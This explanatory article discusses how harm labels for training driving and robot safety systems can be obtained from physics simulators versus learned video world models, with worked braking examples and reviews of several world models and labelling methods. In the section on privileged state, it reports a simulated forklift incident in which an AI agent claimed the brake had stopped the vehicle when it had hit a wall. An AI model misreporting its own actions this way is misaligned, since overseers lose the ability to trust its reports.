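# Obtaining harm labels when training environments are learned world models

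## How a physics simulator supplies harm labels, and what a learned world model lacks

Engineers train and test much of the software for self-driving cars and robots in simulation, where crashes do no real damage. They have usually used a physics simulator, a program that stores an explicit state of the world and updates it using written rules. Developers now also use learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recorded data, often video, to predict what happens after an action in a given situation. Both kinds of program can supply the next camera view to a policy, the system that chooses the actions, but only the physics simulator also keeps a record of where everything is and what is touching what.

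Safety work relies on that record. A harm label indicates whether a situation or action results in a specified harm, such as a collision, fall or injury, or how severe that harm is. A harm reporter is a model trained on these labels to predict what harm a planned action would cause, so that a car or robot can drop the action before carrying it out.

*SIGN* (2025), a navigation system for drones, includes a small harm reporter that takes the current depth image and a proposed movement and returns a probability of collision. A correction step changes the movement when the drone is in danger. The training labels come from Habitat, an indoor simulator that gives collision feedback. Half the labels are yes-or-no, and the other half are graded values based on depth, which make the predictions smoother. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) similarly trains its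 failure classifiers on binary collision labels from a simulator, or on the exact distance to the closest obstacle. In one of its tasks, failure means that the robot's hand touches a bowl.

A camera image does not come with a harm label, and collecting labels on real machines means breaking some of the machines. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs a simulator.

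### Computing a label from the stored state

MuJoCo's *Simulation* manual page describes the state of this widely used physics engine as a vector with four parts: the time, the positions, the velocities, and the activations of any actuators that have internal state. On each step, the engine computes accelerations from this vector and the control signals, then advances the simulation by one small time interval. Anyone who copies the state can restart from that moment and, with the same controls, get the same result. This exact internal state is called privileged state because the trainer can read all of it, while the policy in training gets only camera images and other sensor readings.

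A physics simulator uses geometry to find contacts. Genesis World does this in two phases, according to its *Rigid collision* page. The engine first draws a box around every object and discards the pairs whose boxes do not overlap. For each remaining pair, it computes the contact points, the direction of contact and the depth of penetration in metres. A solver then calculates the contact forces, which a program can read in newtons.

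A physics simulator's harm labels ultimately depend on the signed distance between two bodies, which is positive when they are apart, zero when they just touch, and negative when they overlap. In the version of MuJoCo that *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes, a contact can exert force only if this distance is below zero. Rigid bodies should never overlap, but Le Lidec and colleagues explain that a simulator that advances in fixed time steps cannot prevent this without considerable extra computation, so a slightly negative distance is the ordinary sign of contact.

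For example, a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary cyclist. In the stored state, the car's centre is at 0 m and the bicycle's is at 9.15 m. The car's front is 2.25 m ahead of its centre and the bicycle's rear is 0.90 m behind its centre, so the gap is 9.15 − 2.25 − 0.90 = 6.00 m. With a time step of 0.01 s and no braking, the gap shrinks by 0.10 m per step. It reaches zero after 60 steps and −0.10 m on the 61st, when the engine registers contact. The labelling program then reads the closing speed and compares it with a threshold, here 20 km/h.

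If the car brakes instead with constant deceleration *a*, its speed after covering the gap *d* is √(v² − 2ad), where *v* is the starting speed. A negative number under the root means that the car stops short. From the same saved state, three actions give three results:

| Action | Speed at contact | Contact | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | yes | 1 |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 2 m/s (7 km/h) | yes | 0 |
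| Brake at 9 m/s² | none, stops 0.44 m short | no | 0 |

On video the second and third rows would look almost the same. In the state they differ by the sign of a number.

The threshold has to come from outside the simulator. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits a logistic curve to impact speeds and injuries from GIDAS, a crash database. The chance of a severe or fatal crash is above 20% at 20 km/h and almost 80% at 60 km/h. A developer can use that probability directly as a graded label.

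Harm also depends on mass and collision angle. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) computes an effective collision speed for each party by multiplying their relative speed by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist weighing 90 kg with the bicycle collide at 10 m/s, the effective speed is 9.4 m/s for the cyclist and 0.6 m/s for the car. A logistic function then turns each speed into a harm score between 0 and 1. Every input except the fitted coefficients is already in the simulator. Some simulators also report collisions directly. For example, the collision detector described in the *Sensors reference* for CARLA, a driving simulator, returns the two parties to each collision and the impulse between them.

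Because the simulator logs every step, a label can also depend on what happens next. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, built 2,940 indoor episodes in which a robot and a simulated person share a space. They labelled a moment dangerous if the contact flag came on shortly afterwards, within about a second for collisions with the surroundings. They labelled moments safe when the robot and person were less than 1.5 m apart but did not touch. A harm reporter can learn from these near misses that closeness alone is not harm.

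Even with exact state, someone still has to choose the rule for what counts as contact. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examines this choice for robots that follow written directions through buildings. Its simulator flags a collision when the robot moves less far than commanded. Some other implementations ignore this flag and infer contact when the robot fails to move. They miss the contact if the simulator lets a blocked robot slide along the wall, because the robot still moves.

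### One step of a generative video world model

A generative video world model takes in recent frames and an action, such as a steering angle or a gripper movement. It compresses the frames into arrays of numbers and computes a latent state, the internal activations or compressed codes from which it generates its next output. It then decodes the latent state into new frames, adds them to the history, and repeats the cycle. A sequence that the model generates this way, from its own predictions, is called a rollout. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this loop as standard in recent robotics work.

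The difference from a physics simulator shows when the two are written side by side. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *Physical AI*, split a simulator into a rule that takes state and action to the next state and a rule that takes a state to an observation. Adding the label gives:

- Physics simulator: next state = f(state, action); image = render(next state); label = g(next state).
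- Video world model: latent state = encode(past frames, action); new frames = decode(latent state).

The second line has no g, because g needs arguments with known meanings. In the example of the car and the cyclist, g subtracts one position from another. The latent state has no entry for either position and no list of contacts. Training pushes the generated frames towards the recorded ones, which doesn't require any activation to equal a distance in metres.

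The word "state" can mislead here, because in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) it means a summary of the past that is sufficient for continuing the video, and this summary need not be an explicit variable. *Robotic Video World Models* uses "implicit" for models whose three-dimensional scene exists only inside the network, and "explicit" for those that tie their predictions to a spatial representation built from depth maps or several camera views. Even an explicit model supplies geometry that may be too sparse for fine manipulation, and contact still has to be worked out.

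The learned model may still contain this information. A network that generates a convincing bounce has presumably computed something about where the surfaces are, and some combination of its activations may track the gap between them quite well. But that combination isn't labeled or expressed in physical units, so getting a number requires either training a second network for the purpose or measuring the finished frames.

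### The real outcome and the depicted outcome

The real outcome is what would happen in the physical world after the given action in the given situation. The depicted outcome is what the generated output shows. In a physics simulator, the renderer draws from the same state that the labelling program reads, so the picture and the stored state match by construction.

Software faults can break that agreement. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, had AI coding agents write 25 robot simulations and other agents audit them. In a welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket, but the renderer and the heat model kept a copy at its starting position, so the simulated weld was made where the bracket had been. The auditors could find the fault because the simulator stored the bracket's position, which they could compare with the rendered image. The building agent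 fixed it in the next round.

Both the picture and the state may still differ from reality. Le Lidec and colleagues tested the approximations that common simulators use for contact and friction, and found that some of them severely widen the gap between simulation and the physical world. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, and *Physical AI* warns that in a tight insertion task a soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. In the car example, if the simulator assumes braking at 9 m/s² but the wet road allows only 5, the real car reaches the cyclist at 23 km/h. The simulator's label of 0 is wrong, even though the program read the simulated state correctly.

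With a learned world model, a viewer can judge harm only from the depicted outcome. If the generated video shows the car stopping just short, even a viewer who makes no mistakes will label the action harmless, whatever the real car would have done.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the depicted outcome differs from the true one. It used 300 pairs of nearly identical opening frames on opposite sides of a physical boundary, such as a box pushed slightly less or slightly more than halfway over the edge of a table. Eleven video world models each generated a video from every frame. Two vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images and video) then judged what each video showed, and were told to ignore whether the motion was realistic. A pair counted as solved only if both videos ended correctly and both judges agreed.

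The best model solved 18.3% of pairs, averaged over real and simulated scenes, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score can fall below chance because a model that gives both scenes in a pair the same ending fails that pair. When the researchers put the correct outcome into the prompt, the best model rose to 73.7%. So the models can often generate the right ending when the prompt specifies it, but usually fail to predict it themselves. These results show that a believable video is weak evidence about the real outcome when a small difference decides whether harm occurs. They don't estimate how often a driving model errs, because many of the scenes were designed to sit close to a tipping point and the models received a frame and a text prompt, but no action.

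Images also omit some information even when the events they show are correct. Wang and colleagues showed images from their simulator to three vision-language models and a human expert, and scored the answers against the simulator's contact flags. The best model scored 56% on an average over the label classes, and the expert scored 74%. Each clip showed only three moments, which made the task harder than watching continuous video. But some information would be missing at any frame rate, because no camera covered the robot's whole body and a light touch left no visible trace.

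### What privileged state is worth

Aggarwal and Welleck directly measured what an agent gains from reading the simulator state. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, control simulated robots in 11 of their simulations. With restricted access, it received what a real robot would have: the instruction, camera images, feedback such as joint positions, and documentation of the permitted commands. With privileged access, it could also read the simulator state, including object poses and contact forces. Each agent had three attempts at a task, each lasting three hours. The scene was reset between attempts, but the agent kept its notes and code. A program scored every attempt from 0 to 1 by inspecting the physical state at the end.

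| Agent | Average reward, first attempt | Average reward, third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Privileged access | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Privileged practice, then restricted access | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The privileged agent did better on its first attempt than the restricted agent did on its third. In football and welding, it earned full reward immediately, which the restricted agent never did.

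Verbal hints also provided much of the benefit. In another condition, a coach that had practised with privileged access watched the true state of a restricted student's simulation and answered up to ten requests for hints, without giving positions or other numbers. The student averaged 0.29 on its first attempt, recovering three quarters of the gap between 0.14 and 0.34.

Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the gap to the simulator state alone. But privileged access, as they define it, also exposes the task evaluation, which returns the reward on request, so some of the advantage may come from knowing the reward. The experiment also measures success at tasks such as folding towels and does not directly measure the accuracy of harm labels. An incident with a simulated forklift is more relevant to label accuracy. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model driving the forklift, reported that the brake had stopped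 the vehicle, when it had reversed into the wall of the loading dock. The stored state recorded the collision, which a harm label taken from the agent's account would have missed.

### Why developers use learned models anyway

According to *Physical AI*, hand-built scenes are slow to make and tend to be few and tidy. A hand-written engine also covers only what its developers know how to model. A video model learns from recordings, so it can pick up the look of a real street or the behaviour of materials that are hard to describe in equations. *Robotic Video World Models* adds that such models offer high fidelity without a prohibitive amount of action-labelled data. They also help with rare scenes, because a developer can start a rollout from a text prompt or an edited photograph of something that a test fleet may never have filmed.

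The argument from cost is weaker now that coding agents can write physics simulations, but their output still needs heavy checking. An adversarial auditor, using only commands that a robot could legally issue, found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations that Aggarwal and Welleck built. An engineer can usually trace a physics engine's error to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, whereas a learned model's error is spread across its weights, and measurements on the physical system become the main check on the model.

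## What current driving and robot world models output

A trainer can compute harm labels only from a world model's outputs, and current products differ in how much physical information they provide. The table lists them from least to most.

| Output | What a program can read directly | What is missing for a harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Video, sometimes with sound | Pixel colours, sound levels | Every position, speed and contact |
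| Video with depth or lidar (laser distance readings) | Distances to visible surfaces | Which surface belongs to which object, and contact |
| Video with the machine's own motion or joint states | Where the car or robot itself is | Where everything else is, and contact |
| State vector without video | Every quantity the designers listed | Anything they left out |

Every distance and position in the middle column is a prediction, even when it comes in metres.

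### Video and sound

Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates a scene in real time while a user explores it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents sound, advanced physics and natural human motion as the model's main features. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, and that Google says the model can simulate collisions. However, Genie outputs a collision as video, and Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that it simulates a scene "with no game engine running in the background".

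Genie 4 works with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks a complicated prompt into steps, monitors the scene as it appears and adjusts the steps to keep them on track. This resembles a label reader's job, but Gemini checks progress towards the user's request. Gangwar mentions no score for physical accuracy or harm.

Runway, a video-generation company, lets users of its GWM Worlds 2 model write the physical rules themselves. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes prompts that include "laws" on matters such as gravity and collision. One such law is that gravity behaves as it does on Earth, so fallen leaves lie flat on the pavement. Unlike a physics engine's rules, these laws are sentences that make some images more likely than others.

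The same prompt format includes a list of actions with start and end times, which a developer could easily mistake for an event log. If someone types that a car hits a cyclist between the fourth and fifth second, the list contains that collision even if the video doesn't show it. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes the company's previous model family, which includes a separate version for robot manipulation and accepts robot commands as input.

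Sound could help a label reader, because a bang may reveal an impact that happened out of view. But the generator produces the sound as part of the depicted outcome, so a model that wrongly predicts a near miss will probably leave out the bang too.

The British company Wayve built *GAIA-2* (2025), which generates driving video from several cameras at once for roads in the UK, the US and Germany. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, and James (2025) reports that Wayve designed it specifically for evaluating driving systems. Evaluation requires a verdict on each simulated drive, but multi-camera video provides more angles to label from but no distances. Google's robot simulator, based on its video generator Veo, has the same limitation for a robot arm. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate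 basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

### Camera and lidar: the Waymo World Model

In February 2026 the robotaxi operator Waymo announced a world model that generates lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo started from Genie 3, which had learned from a very large collection of ordinary video, and trained it further to produce the output of the sensors on Waymo's cars.

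A real lidar sensor measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 0.30 m per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 40 nanoseconds has travelled 12 m there and back, and the surface is 6 m away. The Waymo World Model instead computes the pattern of returns that a sensor would probably record in the scene it is generating, so a distance of 6 m in its output is predicted rather than measured.

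Waymo can turn a video from an ordinary camera, such as a dashcam, into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because the simulation derives from actual footage. That is a fair argument for the camera images, but the model inferred every distance in the lidar data from the video, since no lidar scanned the road.

Generated lidar is still more useful than video alone, since a program can subtract one distance from another without first estimating depth. The program must still work out which points belong to the cyclist and allow for the sensor's position on the car. How accurate the distances need to be depends on the rule for harm. The car that approaches a cyclist at 10 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s² needs 5.56 m to stop, so if the generated lidar puts the gap at 6.00 m, the program records no contact. If the true gap is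 5.50 m, the car touches the bicycle at 1 m/s, and a rule that counts any contact as harm gives the wrong label because of a half-metre error. With the 20 km/h threshold, the label stays correct unless the true gap is below about 3.8 m.

Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so nobody outside the company can say whether the model falls within these limits. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Waymo could measure the error on recorded drives by comparing generated lidar with what the cars' sensors recorded, but it may have no recordings of the scenes its announcement features most prominently, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Agreement between the generated camera and lidar data would not show that either is accurate, because one model produces both and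 can place the cyclist too far away in both.

Engineers can control the simulation by supplying driving actions, changing the scene layout (roads, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users), or describing the weather, time of day or a whole scene in words. Layout control provides some information for labelling, because an engineer who places a truck in the scene knows where it should appear.

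Driving actions matter most for harm labels because they let an engineer replay one situation with different choices. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down visually when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, but Waymo says its model stays realistic. Waymo gives the example of asking whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Answering that requires a harm label for the more confident action, and Waymo does not explain in the announcement how it obtains one.

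### Video with the machine's own motion: Cosmos 3

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is a family of models that can generate text, images, video, sound and actions. Its actions come closer to physical state than anything in Genie's output. For a robot, an action contains the movement of the head camera, the movement of the hand and a number for how far the gripper is open. For a car, it contains only the car's own movement.

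The model expresses each movement as a change of pose, meaning position and orientation together. If T(t) is the hand's pose at step t, the action is

ΔT(t) = T(t−1)⁻¹ T(t),

the new pose as seen from the previous one. A developer who knows the starting pose can multiply these changes together to find the hand at any later step. Ten steps of 2 cm straight ahead put it 20 cm from where it began. If a glass stood 19 cm away, the hand has hit it, but *Cosmos 3* does not include the glass's position in an action. The gripper number offers a hint about contact, since a gripper that stops half closed has probably closed on something. Errors also add up along the chain: a 1 mm error in the same direction at every step becomes 1 cm after ten.

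The actions add more information when *Cosmos 3* generates them along with the video, because the motion they describe is then a second prediction that a program can compare with the video. When the developer supplies the actions, they describe only the motion the developer asked for.

NVIDIA's overview of results gives scores for generating images, video and sound, predicting robot video from actions, controlling robots, and answering questions about what happens in a scene. On driving scenes, the larger model scores 79.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 47.2. None of the categories is harm prediction. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced further versions of Cosmos 3 in November, and in December NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a robot model built on Cosmos that learns skills from human demonstrations.

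Another robot model, ProWorld, predicts the robot's joint states alongside the video. A program can use the joint angles and the arm's dimensions to work out where every segment is, including an elbow that the camera does not show.

### comma.ai's simulator and its action labels

The driver-assistance company comma.ai trains its steering software inside a learned world model. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) defines a driving simulator as a generator of driving states combined with a source of correct actions. The source of correct actions produces labels automatically at every step, which solves the problem of labelling a world model, but only for driving skill.

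One step of training works as follows:

1. The policy receives the last two seconds of camera images and chooses a turning curvature and an acceleration.
2. A vehicle model converts this action into the car's next pose, allowing for effects such as delayed steering and wind.
3. The world model takes the earlier images and poses, together with the new pose, and generates the next image.
4. A supervising model, usually trained jointly with the world model, predicts the path the car should take. Running the vehicle model in reverse turns this path into a correct action.
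5. Training moves the policy towards that action.

The supervising model learned its paths from human driving, which rarely shows how to recover from a mistake, so Goff and colleagues also give it one second of the recorded drive from a few seconds later, which they call future anchoring. Suppose the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, but the recording shows the human driver in the middle of the lane a little later. The supervising model finds a path back to the middle, and the label becomes a gentle turn to the right. The policy never gets the future images, so it has to learn the correction from the past alone.

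These labels describe good driving but not how bad the alternatives are. In the example with the cyclist, suppose the correct action is to brake at 9 m/s². A policy that brakes at 8 m/s² and one that brakes at 10 m/s² are both off by 1 m/s², but the first hits the bicycle at 2 m/s and the second stops a metre short of it. Both errors are the same size relative to the action label, so a harm reporter trained on that label could not learn which one ends in a collision.

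Future anchoring also makes harm harder to detect from the generated video. The recorded drive normally ends safely, and the world model generates images that lead to that ending. In one example from Goff and colleagues, a traffic light turns green in the simulation to match the recorded future. A policy heading for a parked car might get a video in which the car recovers just in time. Goff and colleagues do not test this, but it follows from the method, and it would bias labels towards "harmless". Running the world model without the anchor would remove this bias from the images, and their design allows a separate supervising model to supply the actions.

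Goff and colleagues tested whether the generated car goes where they send it. They commanded a sideways shift of half a metre over 25 steps and measured the result with Pose Net, a network that estimates motion, lane lines and the position of the car ahead from images. Over 1,500 rollouts, the generated video showed only part of the shift on average. If a policy swerves towards an obstacle, this kind of shortfall could leave a gap on screen where the real car would have hit it. On real video, Pose Net's own estimate of forward speed was off by 0.46 m/s on average, rising to 0.59 m/s after the image compression that the world model uses, and it misplaced lane lines by about 16 cm.

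As training for steering, the method works well. Goff and colleagues tested the policies in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator.

| Training method | Settles in lane | Completes lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Re-projected real images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The middle method uses a depth map to redraw a recorded image from a slightly different position. It assumes that the scene is static, so neighbouring drivers never react, and comma.ai usually limits it to shifts of less than 4 m. The learned model matches it without these restrictions.

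The policy is also in use on real roads. A companion blog post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, says the work shipped in version 0.10 of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. In a two-month trial with 500 users, drivers kept the system on for 52% of the distance with the policy trained in the world model, compared with 48% with the one trained on re-projected images. These percentages measure usefulness, and Goff and colleagues report no collision or injury figures. The learned policy controlled only the steering. A conventional radar-based cruise-control system slowed the car for vehicles ahead, so the trial provides little evidence about whether action labels can teach a policy to avoid a crash by braking.

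### State vectors without video

Some learned world models do not generate images. The Robotic World Model instead predicts a robot's motion as a list of numbers, and a program can apply a harm rule to this list much as it would in a physics simulator. If the list includes the height of the robot's body, the program can mark a fall whenever the height drops below a set limit. The numbers may be wrong, but the program can read them without interpreting an image. However, the designers must decide in advance what the list includes. If it has no entry for a person standing nearby, no rule can label a collision with that person.

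## Labels read from the generated video by geometry tools, judges and people

The most direct way to label a video-only rollout is to treat the generated frames as camera footage and apply existing tools for real footage. Some of these tools reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, and others are neural networks that recognise crashes. A developer can also have a judge, either a vision-language model or a person, watch the video and assign the label. All of these methods need only the frames, so they work on closed models such as Genie 4.

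### Rebuilding the scene from the frames

A geometry tool estimates, from the video, the positions that a physics simulator would have stored. It estimates the distance to each visible surface (depth) and the camera's position and direction in each frame (camera pose), tracks objects across frames, and places everything in one three-dimensional scene. A program can then compute the signed distance between two bodies and mark contact when it reaches zero.

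Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, built a reader of this kind for NoPeBench, a benchmark that tests whether video world models let the camera pass through solid objects. Its main test uses 100 routes through scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine that stores the full geometry. On each route, the world model first receives frames rendered by the engine, ending between half a second and three seconds before the camera would reach a wall or object. It then generates five seconds of video while the user's command keeps driving the camera into the obstacle. The evaluator works as follows:

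1. VGGT-Ω, a network that reconstructs scenes from images, estimates depth and camera pose in a single pass over the last two seconds of engine frames and the five generated seconds.
2. The program sets the scale. Images alone do not reveal whether a scene is small and near or large and far away, so the program compares the true length of the path in the engine frames with its estimated length, and corrects every distance by that ratio.
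3. It lays the generated camera path over the engine's own map of solid and free space, which has cells 5 cm wide.
4. SAM 2, an object-tracking network, follows the obstacle so that the program can detect its disappearance.
5. A fixed list of rules turns the result into a verdict. For example, the camera has penetrated an obstacle if its centre is further inside solid geometry than measurement error could explain, in at least two consecutive samples an eighth of a second apart.

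The allowance for measurement error ranges from 0.10 to 0.30 m, depending on how closely the reconstruction matched the known path at the start of that video.

Dai and colleagues checked the evaluator's verdicts on 391 videos rendered by Unreal Engine, for which they knew what the camera had done. The evaluator was right on 366 of them (94%). It was right on 149 of the 152 videos in which the camera passed through an obstacle (98%), but on only 199 of the 219 in which the camera collided with a surface and slid along it, as a solid body would (91%). Ordinary contact of this second kind matters most for harm labels.

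This check required the true map, which supplied the correct answers. The evaluator also uses the map in step 3, so it never has to locate the wall itself. If a scene exists only as generated video, a reader must locate both the moving body and the obstacle from the same frames, and its accuracy will probably be lower than 94%.

Generated videos have no known camera path to compare with, so Dai and colleagues compared the verdicts from two reconstruction networks, VGGT-Ω and Depth Anything 3, on 3,350 generated videos. The agreement was 0.89 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the verdicts depend little on the choice of network. But both networks combine frames as if they showed one consistent scene, so both may make the same mistake when a generated video's scene is inconsistent.

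In another experiment, which comes closer to reading a scene without a map, they used Depth Anything 3 as a guard that reconstructs the obstacles from the frames so far, tests whether the next movement would hit one, and stops the camera if so. The guard was a baseline for their own method, which reads the generator's internal activations. With the guard, the share of routes on which the camera went through or erased the obstacle fell to 4% or less for five of the six world models, but only from 95% to 50% for the sixth, Hy-Nomas. Depth estimated from generated frames can therefore be good enough to find a wall, though not with every generator. The guard still took its scale from the engine's frames, and it tended to stop the camera early. On routes where the engine's camera stops at the obstacle, the guarded camera typically came no closer than 0.4 to 1.3 m, depending on the model, partly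 because the guard can act only between chunks of video.

### How a few tens of centimetres change the label

In the earlier example, a car travels at 10 m/s towards a cyclist 6.00 m ahead. If it brakes at 8.5 m/s², it stops after 5.88 m, 0.12 m short of the cyclist, which is a near miss. Dai and colleagues measured the evaluator's position error on 214 engine renders. In nine out of ten videos, the average error was at most 0.20 m with VGGT-Ω, or 0.28 m with Depth Anything 3. An error of 0.20 m in the wrong direction would turn the 0.12 m gap into a 0.08 m overlap, and the near miss would be labelled a collision.

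The risk depends on how close the call is. Suppose the error in the estimated gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and the reader marks contact whenever the estimate is below zero:

| True gap | Chance of a false collision label |
|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 37% |
| 0.12 m | 21% |
| 0.30 m | 2% |
| 0.60 m | below 0.01% |

A developer can add a tolerance, but has to choose between missing some real contacts and flagging some near misses. NoPeBench requires penetration beyond the measurement error, so a shallow contact goes unmarked. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) uses the opposite rule in a benchmark built from real dashcam incidents, where a planned path fails if the car comes within 0.3 m of another road user. The car that stops 0.12 m from the cyclist would pass under a rule like NoPeBench's and fail under the *BADAS-3.0* rule. Each rule suits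 its purpose, since NoPeBench's was meant to avoid wrongly faulting a world model and the *BADAS-3.0* rule was meant to avoid approving a dangerous plan.

Recording a third value, "too close to tell", is safer for training a harm reporter than forcing every case into yes or no. However, many near misses then get this value, and the harm reporter loses them as examples. A car on an open road is rarely within 0.3 m of anything, but a robot handing someone a cup spends much of its time that close, so geometry of this accuracy can label very little of what the robot does.

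Severity is harder to measure than contact because it requires calculating speed from changes in position. If two positions an eighth of a second apart are each wrong by 0.20 m in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 3.2 m/s, or 11.5 km/h, more than half of the 20 km/h threshold used earlier. Errors within one reconstruction tend to be similar from frame to frame, so the speed error should usually be smaller. Measuring over half a second reduces the worst case to 0.8 m/s, but a car braking at 8.5 m/s² loses 4.25 m/s in that time, so its average speed no longer matches its speed at impact.

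A reconstruction can also get the scale wrong. The driving network that Goldshmidt and colleagues built estimates the path a car has just driven from two seconds of video from a single camera. Its average error over six real datasets was 1.18 m. The error fell to 3.5 cm once they had fitted the position, rotation and scale of each path to the true one, so the paths had almost the right shape but mostly the wrong length. On Waymo's cameras, which were new to the network, estimated speeds were about 0.76 of the true ones. If every length in a reconstruction shrinks to 0.76 of its true value, objects that didn't touch still don't touch, but an impact at 25 km/h is measured as 19 km/h, which is below the threshold.

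Calibrating with ten examples of known speed from the same camera reduced the path error to 0.40 m. A generated video has no physical camera to calibrate in this way. A developer could take the scale from the speed the policy commanded, but comma.ai's measurements showed that a generated video may depict only part of the commanded motion.

### Detectors trained on real crashes

A crash detector learns to recognize collisions without the reconstruction step. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) developed one called VLAAD in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. They started with a video network already trained to match clips with text descriptions and added small layers that output a collision score.

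Their training labels apply to whole clips, although a crash fills only a moment. VLAAD therefore divides a clip into T short snippets, gives each a score z(t), and combines them into one clip score:

clip score = (1/γ) · log[(1/T) · Σ exp(γ·z(t))]

The constant γ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. If three quiet snippets each score −3 and one crash snippet scores 4, their plain average is −1.25, which would mean "no crash", whereas the formula with γ = 1 gives 2.6. Training on this combined score pushes the network to respond mainly to the snippet where the collision happens. Locating the collision is also useful for harm labels, because a trainer has to know when the harm occurred to connect it to an action.

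Koran and colleagues tested VLAAD on 1,000 real dashcam clips, half of them with collisions. Its AUC was 0.766, meaning that a randomly chosen crash clip scored higher than a randomly chosen normal clip 76.6% of the time. On images from the CARLA simulator, the AUC was 0.522, barely better than chance, even though they had trained the added layers on CARLA collisions. Retraining the underlying video network as well raised the AUC to 0.672. They attribute the poor result to CARLA's simplified textures and uniform lighting, but the two test sets also contain different kinds of crash, so appearance may not explain the whole difference.

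BADAS-3.0 includes a much stronger detector. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained its risk output on 1.88 million short windows of dashcam video. On a test set of 884 clips of unusual hazards, it reached an average precision of 0.995, where 1 means that every dangerous clip ranks above every harmless one. But this output estimates whether a collision is coming, not whether one happened. A car that brakes hard and stops 0.44 m from a cyclist may deserve a high risk score just before it stops, but its contact label should be 0. A developer could use the risk scores to choose which rollouts to examine more closely, then obtain the label in another way.

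The test sets for these two detectors contain real dashcam footage and, for VLAAD, CARLA renders, but no generated video, so the scores do not show how well either detector would label a rollout. The CARLA result is a reason for caution, because unfamiliar-looking images seem to have removed most of VLAAD's ability to recognise a crash. Generated frames look more like dashcam footage than CARLA's do, but they can show events that no real crash dataset contains, such as two cars driving through each other. A detector that has learned to respond to sudden stops and crumpled metal may give that clip a low score.

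A developer can easily check how the world model's image compression affects a detector by passing real, already labeled crash clips through it and running the detector on them again. comma.ai tested Pose Net on compressed driving video in much the same way. This measures the effect of altered images but not of impossible events. To measure that, people have to label a sample of generated crashes.

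### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer a question about a video without any special training, which makes it the easiest reader to set up. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, used one to evaluate policies that control a robot arm. Each policy acts for 30 seconds inside a world model that generates two fixed camera views and one from the robot's wrist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then receives one frame per second, the task instruction and this scale:

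| Score | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the target object but does not finish, or the world model fails during handling |
| 3 | The world model fails as the robot touches the target |
| 2 | The robot makes an attempt near the target without handling it |
| 1 | The world model fails while the robot approaches |
| 0 | Anything else |

The prompt tells the judge to assess progress from the fixed views and to use the wrist view only to spot the world model's errors, which are most common there. When Jeon and colleagues let the judge use the wrist view to assess success as well, the rank correlation between its scores and a real-robot leaderboard dropped from 0.970 to 0.862.

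With the intended prompt, the average scores of eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with that leaderboard. This is an excellent result for choosing between policies. It is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual labels, because errors on single rollouts can cancel in an average, and the correlation would be the same if the judge added a point to every score.

On about 100 rollouts that Jeon and colleagues compared by hand, GPT-4o's average score was about one point above the human average. In three examples they show, it gave scores of 5, 5 and 4 to videos in which the scene had hardly changed, and described a completed task that the frames did not contain. A one-point shift barely affects a ranking, but it turns a 3 into a success if a developer counts scores of 4 and above as success.

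The procedure would also need changes before it could produce harm labels. A score of 4 can mean that the robot nearly succeeded or that the world model broke down, so harm and model failure need separate entries. Sampling one frame per second would miss four out of five contacts that are visible for a fifth of a second. The final score is the better of the scores for two 15-second halves, and the judge skips the second half if the first was a success, so a robot that puts a glass down correctly in the first half and knocks it over in the second would keep its 5.

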